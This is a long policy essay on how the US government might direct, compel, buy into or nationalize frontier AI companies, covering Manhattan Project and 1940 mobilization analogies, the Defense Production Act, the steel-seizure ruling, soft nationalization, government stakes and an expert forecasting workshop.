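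The Corked Bottle leaves the companies out of its scenario. An AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, leads to a treaty under which governments restrict AGI and admit foreign monitors to their data centers. The United States and China both sign it but secretly keep funding AGI. However, private firms own most of the American data centers that inspectors would want to visit. Washington would have to make those firms admit inspectors, and if it wanted to cheat, it would need some of them to help and keep the secret. Cheating might be easier with a single state project, since fewer people outside the government would know about it.

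### What a single project would need

A government that puts all its frontier AI work in one project gives up some safeguards that come with competition. An employee who thinks a company is reckless can join a rival or go to the authorities, but in a national project there is no American rival to join and the authorities are the employer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to replace these safeguards within the project. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable, and bases her advice on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

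Her first concern is that leaders would learn of a danger too late. She wants technical teams to report at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and each time they scale up effective compute by a set amount. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The companies' safety policies offer precedents for this last trigger. OpenAI tests again after every doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. She also wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for stopping, so that leaders have time to act.

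For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the government set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Any official could write a message, but only the NSA could send it to its final recipients. An AGI project could copy this system, though a single gatekeeper might block a warning.

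She also wants a dissent channel in which a representative speaks for the worried employee, who stays anonymous, and someone has to resolve the complaint rather than just file it. The history of the bomb supports her proposal. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. They sent it through official channels, including Groves's office, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

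Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and would require a positive case for safety before the project moved to each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key decisions, especially the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not also be assessing them. Finding experts independent enough for the board may be difficult if everyone with recent experience works for the project.

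Her most demanding requirement is that the project's leaders be willing to abandon its goal. If the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time, she wants them to stop racing and turn to diplomacy. One division would prepare for crises with rivals, including a theft of the weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power, and another would develop technology for verifying an international agreement. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Officials began it because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued even after they had good evidence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat is the only Los Alamos scientist known to have left for that reason.

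Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far less hopeful. One of the four scenarios in their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a US National Project, in which the government races to build superintelligence to gain control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to keep its lead, protect its weights, work out very quickly how to control superintelligence, and avoid war with countries that expect to lose everything. Even then, a small group of people might end up with enormous power. Barnett and Scher would rather see governments agree to halt dangerous AI development and build the means to enforce the halt.

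The two papers agree on many of the dangers and differ mainly on whether good organization can manage them. Reporting rules and a strong board could plausibly make project leaders less likely to ignore a warning, but they can't make a technical problem easier, and they won't reassure the Chinese government. Barnett and Scher's objection is therefore harder to answer by improving the project's organization. It also applies to private companies, since one that raced to superintelligence would face much the same technical problem, with less help against spies.

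### A weapon that physicists could describe

The Manhattan Project comparison is weakest on what a national AI project would build. Mitre and Predd of RAND argued in 2025 that the government of the 1940s knew what it was building. Once scientists had discovered nuclear fission, physics offered a clear path to a bomb, and everyone would know whether it worked, as they did after the test in New Mexico in July 1945.

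An AGI project would have no such test. The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but then says that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are very different standards for success, and the players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise couldn't agree on a standard either.

Aschenbrenner replies that the bomb looked clear only in hindsight. When Szilard first raised the alarm, many scientists thought a bomb was a remote possibility, and they changed their minds as experimental results came in. Aschenbrenner expects the same to happen with AGI. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims a government must be certain before it starts, but it doesn't address when the government should stop or how it could write a contract for something it can't specify.

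Private funding is another difference, and it may weaken the case for a state project more than its supporters admit. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 percent of US economic output, according to Aschenbrenner's figures in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The same share today would be about $100 billion, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture with several partners. Private investors are willing to fund AI because it has many paying customers, whereas no investor would have funded the Hanford plutonium plant. The government would therefore have to contribute something other than money, such as protection from spies, faster permits or the authority to make rivals cooperate.

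Aschenbrenner also expects AI companies to return to civilian products once the most dangerous period is over. He cites Boeing, which used what it had learned from the B-47 and B-52 bombers to build the 707 airliner, and which still sells civilian jets freely while selling its military aircraft only to governments. But an airliner and a bomber are different machines, and a company would find it much harder to separate a general AI model that writes software from one that attacks it. During the dangerous period, the company would also have to pay for its data centers while its best researchers worked on a military site.

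### The reaction in Beijing

The most serious objection to a national project is that it would provoke the race it was meant to win. *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued against a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI. Schmidt chairs SCSP, which had proposed several such projects two months earlier.

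*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would try to stop the United States from building a weapon that could dominate it. China could hack the project, sabotage its power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The original Manhattan Project was hidden in the desert, though Soviet spies still found it. An AI project would be harder to hide because a giant data center is visible from space and needs its own power plants, and Congress would have to vote on the money.

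Corin Katzke, who co-wrote *Soft Nationalization*, and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government would race to superintelligence only if it thought the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, rivals have a strong reason to stop the leader by force before it finishes. A race would also leave less time to make the technology safe, and a government that won might be too powerful for its own citizens to control. The paper concludes that each side should prefer mutual restraint if it can trust the other to hold back.

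Before Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded to the Commission's proposal with an article headed *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance*. One hostile article is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, Pavel and colleagues describe a scenario in which China fears that it will fall behind permanently and considers radical steps, such as threatening to take Taiwan by force. They compare its position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor.

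Supporters of a project can point out that in this scenario China reacts to America's technical lead, changing military and chip export controls, none of which requires a national project. A private company with the same lead might alarm Beijing almost as much, particularly if Beijing assumed the company would follow Washington's orders. Supporters also deny that restraint would do much for safety. The Special Competitive Studies Project counts at least two Chinese programs that openly aim at AGI, and Kuiken thinks Americans should always expect to be surprised by how far China has come.

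These replies show that the United States can't avoid the danger simply by leaving AI to private companies, but they don't show that a declared national project would be harmless. A company can at least claim to be seeking customers, whereas the Commission calls for a program "dedicated to racing". The SCSP memo also recommends giving the president options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that other countries turn against the United States. A Chinese planner who read it would probably ask for the same options, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect.

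Aschenbrenner thinks a large American lead would make the world calmer, because the United States would have room to slow down and could offer or enforce rules against the spread of superintelligence. This might work if the lead were secure and everyone knew it. The period before that would be the dangerous one, because a rival could still hope to stop the project. Aschenbrenner admits this period would be among the most volatile humanity has ever faced.

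### Apollo and the mobilization of 1940

Some writers accept a large national effort but reject the Manhattan Project comparison. Matt Chessen, who also worked on RAND's exercises, and Craig Martell, once the Pentagon's chief AI official, argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model for an AGI program. They prefer the Apollo program, which they describe as an initiative that involved the whole of society. Apollo was also public, which suits a technology that people already use at work. But anyone could see when Apollo had reached its goal, so the comparison doesn't help determine when an AGI project has finished. The moon landings also didn't threaten to make the Soviet arsenal obsolete, whereas AGI might do that to a rival's arsenal.

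The industrial mobilization that began in 1940 more closely matches what the Commission asked for. Roosevelt brought in William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to help organize production. The government placed enormous orders with many companies, decided who got scarce materials first, and paid for factories that it then leased to private firms. It didn't merge the aircraft makers. This system produced the B-29 bomber, which, as Aschenbrenner notes, cost more than the Manhattan Project. His own favorite examples, Boeing and Lockheed, also fit this model better than they fit the Manhattan Project.

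SCSP's steering committee is modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, a group of scientists and technologists who reported to the president and gave out research contracts. That committee backed radar and also took over the early work on uranium. It could start this work while the prospects for a bomb were still uncertain, and the army took charge only once the project needed enormous factories. Following the same order has a clear advantage for AI, because officials could learn what the companies are building before deciding whether to take control of it.

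A mobilization like the one in 1940 would mainly suit a government that fears losing a race. It would give American companies more chips, power and money, and preserve several competing approaches. It would do much less to prevent theft or accidents, because the companies would keep their model weights and decide for themselves when to start a training run, and no general could order all of them to stop.

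Either wartime model would also depend on how much the companies had to lose. Du Pont hesitated before it agreed to make plutonium, but it gave up only the profit on a product it had never sold. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to give up control of its main business and perhaps merge with its closest competitor. Aschenbrenner puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks, which suggests that he doesn't expect all the companies to agree without pressure.

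## Legal compulsion and nationalization

If a company refuses to join a national project or to sell on the government's terms, officials can try to force it. They can order the company to do the work while its owners keep the business, or they can take the business, its data centers or its model. US law gives the president broad, though largely untested, powers to order private companies to do defense work, but almost no power to take them over. Most forms of nationalization would therefore need a new act of Congress.

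### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. Presidents often use the Act just to spend money. In October 2026, for example, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026), the Trump administration said DPA funding would raise the output of American refineries.

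The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. One lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, so an AI company short of computing power would have to serve the military first. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established.

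The other power goes much further, letting the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the allocation power since. Nobody knows whether this power can force a company to make something new. Some federal agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly and didn't. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

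If the Pentagon ordered a model that a company already sells, but without the company's limits on its use, it would argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. The company would answer that it doesn't sell a model without those limits to anyone, so the order is for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks either side could lose, though the law's sweeping language on allocation arguably favors the government.

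An order to retrain the model to stop refusing requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts have also grown skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes, and the company could argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices. In a similar dispute ten years earlier, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. But the FBI relied on a much more general law, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA.

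Willfully disobeying a DPA order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would be trivial for an AI company, but the prison term might worry its executives. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can do within days. He also thinks the threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. Anthropic resisted such a threat in February 2026, however, and the administration apparently dropped it within days, according to Lawfare.

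Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gave the next expiry date as September 30. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap spending law was signed in early September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that this law moved the expiry date to December 11 at the latest.

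A House bill that passed committee 41 to 0 in April would renew the Act for five years but narrow it. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also cap government control over the civilian distribution of any material at one year, with an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The one-year cap could matter to an AI company that sells mostly to civilians, but the emergency requirement probably would not, because presidents can declare a national emergency on their own authority.

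### The steel-seizure ruling

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither provided it.

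The DPA contained a power to requisition property at the time, but Truman hadn't used it. His lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today couldn't use it.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes, which put Truman in the weakest position. A case about an AI company would depend largely on whether judges read the 1953 expiry as a refusal by Congress or as silence.

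The Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. The wording suits a munitions factory, but a government that used it on an AI company would have to persuade a court that it also covers a general-purpose model with millions of civilian users.

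President Truman could return the steel mills he had seized when the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952. If officials held an AI company for eight weeks, as his administration held the mills, they could copy the model weights. A court could order them to delete the copy but would struggle to check that they had.

### Paying the owners

Even with the approval of Congress, the government must pay "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the market value. The rule covers more than land and buildings. In 1949 the Supreme Court made the government pay the owners of an Omaha laundry for customers they had lost while the army used their plant. In 1984 it ruled that trade secrets can also count as property, which would probably protect at least some of what an AI company knows about training models.

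The government can generally take property before paying for it if a law authorizes the taking and the owners can sue for compensation. But compensation for a whole frontier AI company would be enormous. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026. That is about 46 times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all its DPA work in fiscal 2027. Taking only a copy of the weights might cost much less, but a court would have trouble pricing it without a market in the weights of leading models.

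Regulating an AI company costs a government far less than seizing it. A law that delays a company's release or restricts its customers may cost the owners a lot of money, but courts rarely treat such losses as a taking that requires compensation. A government that cares about its budget therefore has good reason to control AI companies without owning them.

### Which scenario steps need Congress

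The table compares steps from the scenarios and proposals with the law as it stood in November 2026.

| Step | Where it appears | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority for government orders | *AI 2027*; U.S.-China Commission | Title I of the DPA |
| Clearances and security rules for staff | *AI 2027* | A contract, if the company agrees to it |
| Reports on training runs | The Cairo Review | Title VII, which President Biden used in 2023 for an order since rescinded |
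| Giving rivals' computing power to one company | *AI 2027* | Arguably Title I for the use of data centers; Congress for their ownership |
| A duty to hand over a copy of the weights | IAPS | Doubtful under Title I if the company doesn't sell its weights; otherwise Congress |
| Power to halt a training run | IAPS; Amodei | The company's consent, or Congress |
| A merger of the leading companies | Aschenbrenner | The companies' consent and antitrust approval, or Congress |
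| Transfer of a company to the state | IAPS; *AI 2027*, as an option | Congress, with compensation |

The government's legal authority is weakest when it comes to compelling a company to give up control over training or a copy of the model, which are IAPS's two tests for whether a project is government-led. A company can grant both by contract, but if it refuses, a president would be in a much stronger legal position with a new law. In *AI 2027*, rival companies accept token payments for their computing power, which spares the government a lawsuit it might well lose.

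Congress can act quickly if a crisis is bad enough. In July 2008 it gave regulators new powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the government took control of both less than six weeks later. A scenario can therefore plausibly include a government takeover of an AI company if it also includes Congress voting to give the government that power.

### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that the government would probably never need such a vote. American policymakers have favored private competition since the 1980s, and they would have to reverse that position completely to nationalize an industry so important to the economy. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion. Many versions of a full takeover would also have to include the chipmaker Nvidia, which was worth about $3 trillion at the time. Cheng and Katzke thought taking only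 the AI divisions was more plausible but would still wreck the companies' long-term plans, provoke massive resistance and perhaps make the country lose its lead.

They expect the state to use lighter measures instead. Officials could monitor a company's daily work, help to manage it or draw it into government projects. They could limit what it trains, whom it sells to, how customers use its models and how much computing power it gets. Security measures would cover staff, research secrets, cyber defenses and the containment of dangerous models. The state could also buy shares or impose special taxes and rules on the company's profits.

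Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine these measures as needed rather than in a fixed order, choosing a mix that is strong enough to meet the current threat and is legally and politically feasible. A full takeover would be the last resort. In their mildest scenario, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In the next, set in 2029, China develops swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government draws the companies into the defense industry. Only the last scenario, set in 2035, includes a buyout, of a biotech startup whose AI has made it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. A startup is much easier to buy than Google, so none of the scenarios covers the hardest case, the buyout of a company that large.

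One reader objected that the legal and economic obstacles would shrink if the government became truly frightened of superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials might take several years to become that frightened, and that lighter measures would succeed or fail in the meantime. Their reply is reasonable if AI advances slowly enough to leave that much time.

The events of 2026 support the idea that government control grows without ownership, but the government did not escalate gradually from mild measures to severe ones. Officials seem to have used whichever powers were most readily available, blacklisting Anthropic and restricting Fable 5 before Congress had required the companies to pass any safety tests.

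### Four triggers for more control

The Cairo Review expects three stages on the way to a defense-industry model: visibility, conditional permission and operational integration. Cheng and Katzke describe something closer to a set of options than a sequence. The three stages fit the general direction of the relationship between government and AI companies, but not its timing. Anthropic was already doing classified work, which belongs to the third stage, while model testing, which belongs to the first, was still voluntary.

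The essay names four triggers that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

1. A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking, biology or automated research.
2. The government learns too late about a major training run or jump in ability, or can't evaluate it independently.
3. The armed forces come to depend on AI models for cyber operations, targeting or warning of attack.
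4. A rival makes a breakthrough, or China turns out to have combined advanced models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

The essay describes Mythos as an early version of the first trigger. The third had arguably begun too, since the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after falling out with Anthropic. Neither led to a takeover, which the essay treats as a last resort. The triggers are so loosely defined that almost any bad year for AI would include one, so they help explain why government control grows but are less useful for predicting when.

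### Why China may have less need to seize a company

According to an essay in the Cairo Review, China's government can usually get what it wants from AI companies without owning them, a pattern the essay calls steering. China already requires companies to register their models, reviews their cybersecurity, regulates their data and influences who gets computing power. State-owned firms can also draw private ones into national projects as partners or customers. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalize its AI companies overnight, which the essay calls partly true and mostly misleading.

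Beijing also has reasons to hold back. Its leading AI companies depend on ambitious young engineers, commercial customers and open research networks. A state-owned company that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with privileged access to computing power. The essay argues that officials understand this, citing Chinese policy documents that stress pay, mobility and support for private firms.

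According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or war over Taiwan seemed likely. An American breakthrough could also prompt such measures, as could a loss of control over computing power, for instance if companies were training their models abroad. Even then, officials would probably start with stricter licenses, mandatory access or direct instructions. They would formally seize a company only if those failed.

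This comparison suggests that legal ownership is a poor measure of state control. The Cairo Review considers China farther from formally nationalizing its AI companies than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to steering them in practice. It expects the two governments to make opposite mistakes. China may slowly stifle its companies, while the United States may leave its companies alone until a crisis and then improvise. Each government may also misread the other's oversight as preparation for war.

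### Taking over one company

If Congress transferred one leading company to the state and paid its shareholders, the government would get the weights on the first day and could run the model immediately. It is less certain that the government could build the next model. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier AI company, thinks a takeover would probably destroy much of what made the company worth taking.

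The first problem is that new owners can replace the chief executive but can't make researchers stay or work hard. The Constitution forbids forced labor, so researchers can leave, and California law generally lets them join a competitor immediately. Many are already rich and care more about the company's mission than about another million dollars. In jhallard's account, three or four senior people resign within about a month, starting with those working on model safety. The company has to reorganize around the gaps, and those who stay work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves.

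Much of the company's computing power also belongs to other firms. AI companies have signed computing contracts worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, expecting investors to keep funding them. The government would inherit these bills. If it refused to pay, it would hurt the cloud providers that built data centers to meet the demand, and it would need their help to train the next model. It could try to direct the data centers through the DPA, but that would also put it in a dispute with several of the country's largest companies.

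jhallard expects a seized system to fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. Within a year, it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run at home. This may be acceptable for routine military work, where reliability often matters more than the latest abilities, but it would be a serious weakness in cyber operations, where a small advantage can decide who finds a security flaw first.

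If the government seized one company, the others would go on training models, hire the people who left it and take on its worried customers. With fewer customers, the seized company would have less data for improving its products. The government could respond by taking all the leading companies, but this would multiply the cost and leave researchers with little choice except to work for the state, change fields or go abroad. It could also forbid private competitors, much as Congress banned private ownership of nuclear material in 1946. That would need another law, which would not bind Chinese companies.

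jhallard's scenario is a thought experiment, and some of its early steps already look doubtful. jhallard expected a public fight with the government to scare off investors and leave a company short of money, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion eight months after its blacklisting. Investors may have assumed that the government would exclude Anthropic but never seize it, so the case isn't decisive. It does suggest that AI companies can withstand such a fight better than jhallard thought.

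jhallard also concedes that the staff's bargaining power may not last. AI companies are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, whereas one run by 15 executives and a great deal of software would be much easier for officials to control. A patient government might therefore get a better result by waiting, although waiting would not help a government that feared what those automated systems would do.

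The drawbacks of a takeover also depend on its purpose. The slowdown in jhallard's account should alarm a government that wants the best model in the world. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run might welcome the slowdown, but it would still have to deal with the companies it hadn't taken over.

### Arguments for and against public ownership

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall (2025), who used to work at the Pentagon, argues that the country should plan for nationalization in case AGI threatens the constitutional order or gives someone enough power to escape checks and balances. He told an audience of AI specialists that AGI might be about a thousand days away. He described a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that allies could buy into, and admitted that libertarians like himself would hate the idea. He also wants a treaty with China, because he thinks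 nobody can win a race to AGI. Planning for nationalization is sensible, since officials who improvise it are likely to do it badly. But if the danger is too much power in a few hands, giving the technology to a president could make it worse.

In a Guardian article summarized in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders propose that the United States consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if neither can survive in the market. They argue from the economics of the industry, in which models are very expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese open models are nearly as good and much cheaper. They would split the companies between national laboratories, which would do the research and build the products, and a public utility, which would run the computing infrastructure. Without advertisers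 to please or a race to train ever larger systems, the models could be more transparent.

Schneier and Sanders's plan to take over a failed company has a practical advantage over every other kind of takeover, because the government would owe the owners little and researchers would have fewer rivals to join. Pay would still be a problem, since Schneier and Sanders want it to be in line with the civil service. But investors who were putting tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic in November apparently didn't expect it to fail soon.

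In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take over AI companies now rather than wait for a collapse. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for one regulatory power doesn't make smaller harms legal. He is more persuasive when he points out that some researchers say their products might kill everyone, and outsiders can't tell whether this is a sincere warning or a sales pitch. This is a strong argument for independent inspection of the companies, but that doesn't require the government to own them.

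Adam Thierer opposes such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). R Street is a free-market think tank, and Thierer argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work. If the government partly owned the industry, he says, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He rejects even "soft" nationalization, by which he means public shareholdings and profit-sharing. Cheng and Katzke use the same term for control that may involve no ownership, so people debating soft nationalization may be discussing different policies.

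Thierer's case is strongest when a government wants prosperity or a share of the profits, because taxes can provide both with less interference. It is weaker in the emergency Beall describes, because a government that believed a company was about to lose control of a dangerous system would care more about preventing that than about the variety of products on the market.

### "Potential nationalization" in a Senate bill

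In Congress, nationalization has come up only as a subject for study. A Cairo Review essay attributes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" to a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, but the phrase appeared earlier in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. Blackburn's draft may have borrowed it.

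The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One of the program's eight tasks would be to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill mentions nationalization as one option. The department would propose these options but would gain no power to carry them out.

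More immediately, the bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model unless they complied. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The government could then obtain a copy of a leading model without buying or seizing the company. However, the bill provides this access for evaluation and doesn't clearly let officials use the model for their own purposes, so it probably wouldn't meet the second IAPS test.

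The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) called the bill's nationalization clause ominous. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praised it as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. As of June 2026, however, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

### Government shares in AI companies

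Talk of the government buying shares has gone further. In June 2026, Trump said that officials would look into public stakes in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest ones. In July, reports emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic held similar talks. R Street cites reports of preliminary talks with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration, according to CoinGape. When TIME later asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he said, "I might."

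Trump's model is the government's 2025 purchase of Intel shares. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker, took no board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. The purchase gave taxpayers a share of any profits but officials almost no say over what Intel makes.

A similar stake in OpenAI would work much the same way. Shareholders vote on directors and a few major transactions, and the directors appoint the executives who decide when a training run starts and whether a model is safe to release. An owner of 5 percent loses any vote on which the other shareholders agree, and without a board seat it may hear about a dangerous model no sooner than the public does. Under the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted by 2025, even a large investor could not count on choosing the board, because a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's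 directors and a trust can elect most of Anthropic's.

At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion. Officials deciding whether to delay one of its models would know that a delay might cost the Treasury billions of dollars, and they might be tempted to treat its competitors more harshly. A small stake could therefore make the government a worse regulator while giving it little control over the company. But if the shares carried ordinary votes, Sanders's 50 percent stake would let the government block most decisions that need shareholders' approval.

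Officials can get control for far less money. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants early. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs and releases. The government had leverage over Nippon because the purchase needed its approval. An AI company that isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer would agree only if it needed something else from Washington badly enough.

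## How likely forecasters think each arrangement is

The most structured forecast of government control is in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked eleven people how likely a government-led project was and which of five forms it would take. The forecast uses IAPS's strict definition of such a project, which requires the government to acquire a model. A golden share or a 5 percent stake in an AI company would not by itself meet that definition.

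### How the workshop ran

The organizers listed 82 candidates, partly from their own professional networks, and invited 26. Eleven took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The three-hour online workshop had a facilitator from RAND. It followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which participants compare and revise their estimates but don't have to agree on one.

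Participants had to assume that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10, a system that speeds up AI research tenfold, by the end of 2035. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. They first gave estimates and written reasons individually, then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, followed by data on 35 past American innovations. After a discussion, they made their final estimates.

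Each estimate consisted of a median and a 90 percent interval. To give the interval a clear meaning, the organizers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information, and to give the range they were 90 percent sure would contain that forecaster's answer. A wide interval therefore means that a participant thought better information could change the answer a lot.

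### The results

The median estimates averaged 34 percent, and the intervals ran on average from 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Where the experts had worked may partly explain the gap.

| Form of project | Average probability | Share of the 34 points |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | 41% |
| Private contractor | 9% | 26% |
| Government lab | 4% | 12% |
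| Nationalization midway | 4% | 12% |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | 9% |

The remaining 66 percent covers every outcome in which no government-led project builds the first AIR-10. The forecast assumes that an American developer builds an AIR-10 by 2035, so all the figures would be lower for anyone who doubts this. Someone who gave it a 50 percent chance would put the probability of a US government-led AIR-10 by 2035 at 17 percent.

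The consortium ranks first partly because of how the organizers defined it. It includes any project with two or more developers, as two participants pointed out, while the other four forms divide single-developer projects among them. Those four total 20 points, so participants thought a single developer more likely than a group.

Nationalization and legal compulsion make up only 7 of the 34 points, but participants may have seen a higher than 7 percent chance of the government coercing a company. A consortium can include companies that the government has taken over or compelled, and a company nationalized before the decisive training run counts as a government lab. If every consortium and every government lab involved coercion, the total would be 25 points. Takeovers after the run fall within the 66 percent, because the government wouldn't have controlled the training. The workshop therefore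 produced no overall probability of nationalization, although readers could easily mistake the 4 percent for one.

Participants also estimated a 46 percent chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there was one. Combined with the 34 percent chance of a government-led project, this implies roughly a 16 percent chance of a military or intelligence project and an 18 percent chance of a civilian one.

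### Why participants favored some forms over others

The main argument for a government-led project of any kind was national security, especially if China seemed to be catching up with or overtaking the United States. However, four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because of its pro-market principles or its lack of expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three expected officials to acquire a system only after it existed and they had seen its strategic value.

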